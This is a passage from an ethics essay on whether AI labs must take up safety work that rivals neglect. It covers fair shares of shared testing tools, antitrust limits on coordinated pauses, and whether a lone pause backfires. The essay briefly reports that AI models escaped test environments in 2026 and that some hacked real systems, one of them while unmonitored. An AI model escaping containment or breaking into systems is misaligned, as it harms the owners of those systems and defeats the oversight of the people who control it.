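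This is the reverse of the effect Cohen feared, since one company's extra effort leads its rivals to do more instead of less. Both effects can occur. When a lab publishes a testing tool, its rivals no longer need to pay for their own and may be tempted to spend less. But a lab that attracts good researchers by being careful gives its rivals a reason to be careful too, because they compete for the same people.

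Amodei's evidence for his mechanism is mostly his own experience of recruitment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practices they think it wants to hear about, which would give rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits. His main objection is that the level of safety Anthropic treats as the "top" is woefully inadequate. He also thinks that by building ever more capable models in order to lead, the company encourages others to race on capability as well. Amodei accepts part of this, saying that a leading company pulls others up more strongly but also speeds up the whole field.

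CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed the public release of its newest model by six weeks and limited its employees' use of it, to improve its protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. Amodei said that the delay could continue if the company was not satisfied by January. A Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting, 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), instead describes the six weeks as a postponement of the model's initial training. The difference matters to rivals because a lab that only delays a release can keep improving its next model in the meantime.

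OpenAI had already paused some of its work. According to Constantin, in August it paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety. 凤凰网 reports that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable model, and that the company says this hurt it competitively.

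### Who is falling short?

To say which labs have left slack, we would need to know what each is doing and what its fair share is. The lengths of the companies' pauses don't settle this, because Anthropic's six weeks and OpenAI's two weeks cover different activities, and a lab may need a longer pause because it prepared badly. OpenAI paused after its own security failures, so it may partly have been repairing harm it was responsible for, as the man who poisoned the river would have to.

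Spending is a little more informative. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring examines every piece of text its models generate during certain kinds of training and use, and adds about 20 per cent to the computing power they need. A rival without monitoring would not need the extra computing power. But spending shows how much a lab sacrifices, not how safe its models are, and a more efficient lab might achieve as much with an extra 10 per cent. A lab could also monitor its own models thoroughly without contributing to shared safety goods, if it published nothing that others could use.

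Safety failures are also weak evidence that a lab is neglecting its share. CyberScoop reports that during the summer of 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from test environments, and that some of them hacked into real systems. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Such a mistake can be innocent or negligent, and only a negligent lab counts as a defaulter. A lab that looks hard for such incidents and publishes them may also appear worse than one that does neither.

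For the 2025 editions of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, asked a panel of independent experts to grade leading AI companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. No company received an overall grade above C+, and Meta and xAI received a D in both editions.

Such grades can show that some labs do much less than others by the graders' standards, but not that a company with a C+ is a complier. If nobody meets the standard, every company may be a defaulter to some degree, and a lab that calls itself careful might only be the best of the defaulters. The panel also had to rely largely on what companies disclosed, and it graded them without first working out how to divide the total burden. Like the three countries around the polluted lake, the labs could each defend a different rule,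 such as shares based on revenue or on how dangerous each company's models are.

Outside reviewers who work within the labs can learn more than graders who read public documents. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's, and CyberScoop names METR among them. METR's calculation about the speed of progress shows the benefit because it used figures missing from the public version. However, Anthropic could require redactions, and METR was reviewing only one lab. To find the slack, reviewers would need similar access to all of the labs and a common measure.

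A common measure is hard to find even for capability. Pachocki and his colleagues have suggested setting thresholds by "perplexity", which measures how well a model predicts text. According to 凤凰网, Pachocki concedes that perplexity is difficult to compare across labs and does not fully reflect the gains from models reasoning longer.

### Agreeing to slow down

Many people inside the companies think that no lab can solve the problem alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of AI development. They did not claim that their employers had already done their fair share. Their description would fit an industry in which no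 company does its share because each refuses to go first, as well as one in which a few companies do.

The chief executives have made similar proposals. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees in September about the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. In November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for common standards so that more cautious companies would not be at a competitive disadvantage, though they did not say who would enforce them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours combining collective action among labs with government measures. Amodei wants legislation. CyberScoop reports that he would rather require labs to pause until their safeguards are ready than limit their computing power, because a pause rewards companies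 for building safer technology.

Enforceable rules would settle what each lab's fair share is, which nobody has yet done, and would remove much of the advantage a lab gains over careful rivals by neglecting its share. A voluntary agreement could do some of this, but the companies would have to agree on what to limit and trust one another to do it. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will discover how hard it is to get all the leading developers to agree.

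Competition law is a further obstacle. Customers usually lose when rival companies agree to hold back their products, and US antitrust law treats many such agreements as illegal. An agreement to pause dangerous models might protect the public, but it would still be an agreement among competitors to release less. Anthropic has asked for an antitrust waiver. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused leading labs of an illegal pact to slow AI development, though the accusation does not show that such a pact exists.

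The legal risk makes the labs' conditional promises harder to use. A lab can publish its own policy and pause without an agreement. But it cannot easily learn from public statements whether all its competitors have contained the danger, and Anthropic needs to know this before one of its promises applies. To find out, a lab may have to discuss unreleased models and planned delays with its competitors, and those conversations could become evidence in a lawsuit.

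## What a lab owes when its rivals neglect safety

Until someone can enforce common rules, a lab that has done its fair share must decide for itself whether to do more. Philosophers have discussed taking up slack mainly in the case of rescuers, donors and states, and researchers who study AI races do not ask who must take it up. Most of the conclusions about labs below are therefore inferences from their arguments, not positions any of them has defended.

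A careful lab should expect its rivals to leave some slack. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety by giving each a reason to develop faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many harms would fall on outsiders and be hard to trace to their source, so companies have less reason to prevent them.

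How much the careful lab owes depends on what its rivals have neglected. Some safety work keeps a lab's own models from doing harm, and some produces shared safety goods. The rest is safeguards on rivals' models, which only the rivals can put in place.

### Keeping its own models from doing harm

Murphy's limit applies to beneficence but not to the duty not to harm. A rival's dangerous model therefore does not reduce what a lab owes the people its own models might hurt, and the fair-share view does not limit how much the lab must spend to protect them.

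A rival's neglect can even make this duty more expensive. Anthropic recommends protecting the most capable models against the strongest plausible thieves not bound by a credible safety regime. Labs inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats, so a lab that stays outside adds to the others' security costs. Similarly, a chemist who stores poison has to buy better locks if burglaries increase, although the burglars are at fault. If she can't afford the locks, she can stop storing the poison. A lab that can't secure a model can likewise decline to build it, so it can't claim inability as an excuse, as a rescuer who can't swim could.

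Companies often reply that restraint would make no difference because someone else would do the same thing. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) describe this excuse as common among firms and countries that sell weapons to dictatorships and banks that sell toxic products. Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, quote Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Banks, who was questioned in the Irish parliament about lending before the 2008 crash. He said that if his bank had stopped lending, its competitors would have served its customers within a week. He may have been right, but his bank's loans still helped inflate the bubble.

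The excuse is even weaker when companies use it about each other, as Finley's swimmers Jones and Smith did. If two labs each release a model that helps amateurs make a virus, each can truthfully say that the other lab's model is available anyway, but the help would no longer be available if both stopped.

The excuse is better when the information really is everywhere. A model that explains something found in every school textbook adds almost nothing to the danger, so blocking the explanation would be wasted effort. Rivals' conduct can therefore change which precautions are worth taking. But the lab must show that a particular precaution is useless before dropping it, and it still owes any other precautions that would protect people from its models.

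### Four labs and a shared good

The two views disagree about shared safety goods. Suppose testing tools that any lab could use would cost $1,000 million, and four labs ought to divide the cost in proportion to revenue. If annual revenue is $40 billion for lab A, $30 billion for B, $20 billion for C and $10 billion for D, each lab's fair share is 1 per cent of its revenue. B and D pay nothing, which leaves slack of $400 million. The table shows what each lab would pay, in millions of dollars.

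| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone complies | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| A and C stop at their fair shares | 400 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 600 |
| A and C split the slack by revenue | 667 | 0 | 333 | 0 | 1,000 |
| A stops at its fair share and C pays the rest | 400 | 0 | 600 | 0 | 1,000 |

On the fair-share view, C owes 200. On the slack-taking view, C owes 333 if A also helps, because A earns twice as much and so covers two thirds of the slack. If A stops at its fair share, completing the tools would cost C 600, which is 3 per cent of its revenue and three times its fair share.

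If C pays 600, it can fairly claim 300 from B and 100 from D. On the slack-taking view, it also has a complaint against A, which paid its fair share but left C to pay the 267 of slack that A should have covered. If B and D refuse to pay, C could ask A for the 267 and leave A to pursue them, as one joint debtor pursues another.

Before C pays extra, it should check whether B has defaulted. B may have spent 300 on a different shared good, such as published research on controlling models. If the world needs both goods, the total cost is 1,300 and B's share is 390, so B is only 90 short. C's share rises to 260.

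What C should do also depends on whether the tools work separately. If they do, A and C's combined fair shares of 600 buy 60 per cent of them, and each extra payment adds some protection. If the tools are useless until the set is complete, paying only those shares would waste the money, so A and C should either finish the project or spend the 600 on something smaller that works.

Stemplowska's argument covers only dire need, and the people AI might harm are at risk rather than already drowning. Whether the risk is grave enough depends on its size. Suppose the missing $400 million would reduce the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would kill ten thousand people, the money would save a hundred lives on average, at $4 million each, and C could almost certainly save more people by giving it to famine relief. If the disaster would kill ten million, the money would save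 a hundred thousand lives on average, at $4,000 each, and the case for paying would be far stronger.

The labs' own models create the danger, so the labs are not bystanders. If C cannot make its models safe without spending 250 on the tools, it must spend the 250 or not build the models, even though its fair share is 200. The duty not to harm requires this, so Murphy's limit does not apply. We need the slack-taking view only to explain why C should spend more than 250 to protect people from other labs' models.

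If C pays for the tools, its competitor B can use them free and spend the 300 it saves on computing power for its next model. This makes the arrangement more unfair to C, and it could make the world less safe if B uses the money to build something dangerous sooner. C would then have to subtract the extra danger from the good the tools do. The tools might not be worth publishing if B would not use them on its own models and C could have built them for its own use for less money.

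Unlike Jane, C usually has time to bargain. It can offer to pay 333 if A pays 667, and publicly ask B and D to pay their shares. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that labs collaborate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. An agreement to share research costs does not delay any company's products, so it should raise less concern under competition law than an agreement to pause. But C should not wait for A to agree if the danger will arrive first.

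The slack-taking view is therefore more convincing about shared goods when the danger is grave, extra money would buy real protection, and nobody else will pay in time. If the missing good would prevent only minor harms, the fair-share view is more plausible, and C may stop at 200. In cases between these, someone who counts unfairness as a burden, as Horton does, could require C to pay 333 but not 600.

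### Getting rivals to protect their own models

C cannot install safeguards on B's models, however much it spends, just as Jones could not supply Smith's half of the antidote. But C can do more than ask B to improve its safety practices. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* recommends that companies correct harmful misconceptions about AI development, work together on research problems, open their work to appropriate oversight, and give one another incentives to meet safety standards.

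Companies can also ask governments for rules. The philosopher Joseph Heath thinks that market competition licenses some exemptions from everyday morality but doesn't remove the need for moral restraint. According to Silver and Garofalo, he holds that firms in industries that regularly exploit market failures have a duty to lobby for better regulation. They agree, and add that lobbying is unlikely to cost enough to put a firm at a competitive disadvantage.

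Even the fair-share view can require C to press B and D to contribute, although nobody would need to press them if everyone complied. Murphy's principle requires C to use its limited sacrifice wherever it does the most good. Suppose C could spend 20 of its 200 on a campaign for a law that would probably make B and D pay the missing 400. If that would do more good than spending the last 20 on testing tools, C should spend it on the campaign.

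The slack-taking view would require C to campaign in addition to paying its 200, which is more plausible. Campaigning would be a small burden for C, and the danger from B's models could be great. Anthropic says it tries to advance its industry-wide recommendations through example, technical research, industry groups and policy advocacy. Analysts at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) say its advocacy seems to fall short of what its own reasoning implies. They argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, the company should press harder for strong rules, though they recognise that the political climate makes this difficult.

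C's advocacy could also serve C more than the public. Companies sometimes shape regulations to entrench their position, and a careful lab might propose rules that it already meets and its smaller competitors can't afford. C would be more convincing if it backed rules that also burdened C.

### What is too much for a company

A rescuer may stop when the next rescue would require too great a sacrifice from her, but a company has no life that the sacrifice could ruin. Neither Murphy's limit nor Cullity's gives a way to measure a company's losses separately from those of the people connected with it.

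In *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?*, Stephanie Collins argues that moral obligations are never too demanding on a company, a charity or a state. She accepts that such groups can have obligations, because their members follow a shared procedure that gives the group its own goals and decisions. In *Collectives’ and Individuals’ Obligations*, Collins and Lawford-Smith argue that groups' obligations are on a par with those of individuals. But Collins denies that groups share an individual's right to refuse a heavy sacrifice.

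She first considers the view that an obligation is too demanding on a group if it is too demanding on its members. Suppose a campaign's only aim is justice and its staff have no free time. The work is very hard on them, but it isn't too demanding on the organisation, because it is what the organisation exists to do. The staff's exhaustion may still cancel the obligation, just as a stranger's suffering might release me from a promise to a friend, but it would do so because the staff matter as people with private lives.

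Collins then argues that the usual reasons for morality to protect a person's deepest goals do not apply to groups. On her view, a group can object to a moral demand only because it cannot meet the demand or because meeting it would harm other people. For example, a small family petrol station might go out of business if it switched to sustainable energy. The relevant questions would be whether it is able to switch and how switching would affect the family and others, not whether the station itself would suffer.

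If Collins is right, C cannot refuse to pay 600 merely because that is a lot of money, but it can point to effects on people:

- Staff might lose their jobs, which is a real harm, though a smaller one if other labs would hire them.
- Investors might lose money. They have a claim to honest management, but they cannot authorise a company to endanger people when they would have no right to do so themselves.
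- A release several months late might cost customers something they need, such as a medical product. It might also cost C its lead, which matters to other people only if C uses its position to make AI safer.

C might also have enough money for the project but too few researchers. If building the tools would take only 3 per cent of its revenue but half of its safety researchers, C might have to leave its own models badly protected. The duty not to harm should come first, so C may refuse to take up slack with the people it needs for its own safeguards.

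Other philosophers are more sympathetic to companies fighting for survival. Silver and Garofalo compare competing firms to people in Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, where no authority protects anyone's vital interests. The law stops a rival from burning down your factory but not from taking all your customers. A firm in that position might have an excuse, so it would not deserve blame even though it acted wrongly.

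They also argue that this excuse requires more than most of its users realise. The firm must be an agent whose survival matters morally in its own right, which most philosophers who believe in corporate responsibility deny. They quote Gregory Kavka, who wrote that a corporation "has no significant moral right to survive". Even if it had one, the burden would be on the firm to show that compliance would leave it at a net competitive disadvantage and that no less harmful strategy would avoid this. The excuse also does not cover the managers who carry out the firm's policy.

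Under these conditions C would probably have no excuse for refusing a single payment of 333, since Silver and Garofalo think one-off contributions rarely put a firm at a disadvantage. It might have an excuse for refusing to pay 600 every year while B and D spent what they saved on better models. Before claiming that excuse, it would have to consider cheaper ways of doing the work and cuts elsewhere in its budget.

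Robert Hughes goes further in *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, arguing that businesses must obey laws that directly define who may use which resources, even if their competitors break them and obeying will bankrupt the business. On his view, a shop must pay its taxes even if its rivals hide their cash sales. He does not extend this to every just law, and he allows that fairness or self-preservation may justify breaking others. If a law enforces a duty that exists anyway, the law's moral weight depends on how serious that duty is. A duty not to risk thousands of deaths is more serious than a duty to declare cash sales, so it would be strange if a lab could neglect the first to survive when a shop may not evade tax to survive.

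Hughes also lists what a threatened business can do before it breaks the law. It can sue, lobby for better enforcement, publicise its rival's conduct, cut costs or produce on a smaller scale. He warns that businesspeople may deceive themselves into thinking an honest firm cannot survive. Lab executives face the same temptation, and the forecasts they rely on are at least as uncertain.

### Whether a lone pause would make things worse

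Anthropic has a different reason for not promising to pause alone, which is that the least careful labs would then set the pace and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. If that is true, even Singer would not want the careful lab to pause. The argument has several premises:

1. The lab's rivals would carry on at much the same speed, or faster.
2. A less careful lab would then be the first to reach dangerous capabilities.
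3. The lab that paused would lose research and influence that make AI safer.
4. These losses would outweigh what the pause achieved.

Whether rivals would carry on depends partly on how they respond to restraint. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which players chose between safe and unsafe development. Players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. So a rival might respond to restraint with restraint, and a leader's pause might make the players behind it less desperate. But the leader might itself take more risks once it had fallen behind. Players in a simplified game also have much less at stake than companies.

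*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that racing is the best choice whatever others do, because racing makes opponents more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states instead of labs. There, a mutual pause becomes stable more easily when the winner's advantage is smaller, and moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause rational in more cases. If the same holds for labs, the assumption that racing is always best is most plausible when they believe that the first to succeed will win almost everything and that success is certain.

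The labs' own pauses in 2026 are better evidence than a game. OpenAI's complaint that its September pause hurt it competitively suggests that its rivals gained, but does not show that they became less careful or that the danger increased. To show that, we would need to know whether they brought forward releases, cut testing or hired staff to exploit the pause.

The premise about who reaches dangerous capabilities first depends on how far ahead the careful lab is. Suppose it leads its nearest rival by four months and both advance at the same speed. If it pauses for three months, it stays ahead, and new capabilities arrive three months late. If it pauses for ten months, the rival takes the lead after four, and new capabilities arrive four months late. Either pause gives the world more time unless the rival speeds up. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead fits this reasoning.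 The premise also requires the new leader to be less careful. If the nearest rival is equally careful, the labs with the weakest protections do not set the pace until they overtake it too.

The third premise depends on how much valuable safety research needs the newest models, and on whether other labs copy a company because it leads. GovAI reports that 11 other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's after 2023. This shows that a company can influence its rivals, but Anthropic's influence may have come from publishing a good idea early, which a lab with weaker models could also do. A lab that paused could test the premise by keeping its safety team at work on existing models and seeing which projects stalled.

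Assessing the last premise means comparing all these effects. Suppose a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe from the lab's own models by 2 percentage points, and that the alarm it caused among governments would remove another 0.2. If rivals' progress added 1.5 points and the lost safety research added 1, the pause would increase the total risk by 0.3 points. If the lost research added only 0.5 points, the pause would reduce the total risk by 0.2. When the result is this close, nobody can estimate these quantities precisely enough to be confident whether a pause would raise or lower the risk.

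There is disagreement even about whether a pause would alarm governments. Researchers at GovAI think it would have been a credible signal of danger and could have galvanised action. Karnofsky expects the opposite in the present political climate, because the evidence of danger may stay ambiguous for a long time. He thinks a lab that stopped during that period would look deluded and make it easier for its competitors to raise money and recruit. He adds that people take an offer of a draw more seriously when it comes from a player who is winning. But he thinks a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances.

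The comparison must also include the harm a careful lab does by staying in the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time to work out how to control AI, divert money from safety research, and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. A careful lab that stays in adds to the competitive pressure, so the net value of its presence is less than the value of its safety research.

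### Effects and sacrifice

The claim that a pause would make the world less safe is different from the claim that it would demand too much of the lab. If the pause would backfire, the lab has no slack to take up by pausing, just as the first crew had no reason to build its half of the flood wall higher than the other half. If the pause would help but would ruin the company, the lab would have to argue that pausing demands too much, and Collins's view leaves few ways to argue that.

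If a government offered to compensate the lab, its staff and its investors for everything they lost by pausing, and the lab would then pause, its objection was about sacrifice. If it would still refuse because a reckless rival would take the lead, its objection is about the effects of pausing.

Karnofsky wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", though he says that he does not value business goals for their own sake. He thinks that very costly requirements distract safety staff, encourage employees to follow only the letter of the rules and provoke a backlash against safety in general. This is an argument about effects rather than a limit on how much a lab should sacrifice, and it could be true of some expensive precautions and false of others. It supports choosing precautions that reduce risk more for the same cost, but a lab that accepts it should still be willing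 to bear a large cost when the reduction in risk is also large.

Even if a lab is right that continuing would reduce the total danger, it still has a duty not to harm people, and some of the remaining danger would come from its own models. A consequentialist will accept that because the total is lower. Others think that we may not endanger people just because someone worse would otherwise endanger them more. The lab could reply that it is not sacrificing some people for others, since nearly everyone its models endanger would be in greater danger if it stopped. That is a serious reply, but nobody has asked those people whether they accept the risk, and the lab profits if the reply is accepted. The lab should therefore need much stronger evidence to justify building a dangerous model than to justify declining to pay for someone else's tools.

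The argument also applies only to pauses that would make a lab lose its place among the leaders. It does not excuse a lab from taking precautions that barely slow it down, paying its share of the cost of testing tools, or pressing for regulation. Researchers at GovAI suggest that Anthropic could promise a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, and could require its board's approval before releasing models above a set level of capability. These promises would burden the lab little, so competitors' behaviour is a poor reason not to make them.

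### An argument that any lab can use

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Savior's Trap", in which a developer believes that its rivals are less safe and therefore hurries to get ahead of them. If four labs all believe this about one another, at least three are wrong, but all four speed up and the total danger increases. A lab that sincerely cares about safety can still fall into the trap, because that concern is its reason to hurry. Before a lab speeds up for this reason, it should be able to explain why an impartial person would believe its claim to be safer over the same claim from a rival.

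Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, fears that pointing to worse competitors will become an almost universal excuse for going ahead, however great the risk. He notes that the escape clause in Anthropic's previous policy applied only once a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Under the new policy, the company is willing to reach such thresholds first unless its rivals have committed to restraint.

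Hobbes's followers disagree about when a firm may break a rule that its rivals might not keep. Kavka excused only defensive violations, by which a firm protects itself when others are already breaking the rule. On the Hobbesian view that Silver and Garofalo develop, a firm can be excused because it has no assurance that others will keep the rule, so it might even break the rule first. As they report, Heath objects that people tend to see their own violations as defensive and everyone else's as offensive, so each feels entitled to defect, which makes the original problem worse. Silver and Garofalo try to make the test more objective by asking what disadvantage a reasonable management team would recognise. AI labs would find that test hard to apply, because each knows little about its rivals' unreleased models.

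A strict rule may tempt a lab to underestimate the danger of its models. Karnofsky says that under the old policy Anthropic felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, since the alternative was a pause that he thought would do little good. He does not think that the company actually made unreasonable judgements. A flexible rule may instead tempt a lab to exaggerate what its rivals would do. Outside reviewers could check for both problems.

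It would also help if a lab said in advance what would make it stop. Karnofsky has a private document about the circumstances in which he thinks a lab would be right to pause alone, and says he may adapt it for publication. He does not want to turn it into a commitment, because he doubts anyone can specify those circumstances reliably. But a lab could publish such a list without binding itself, and outsiders could then see whether it changed the list when the circumstances arose.

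In April 2026 Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that his prediction was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. The six-week delay the company announced in November is some evidence against his prediction, though it is short and may have affected only a release.
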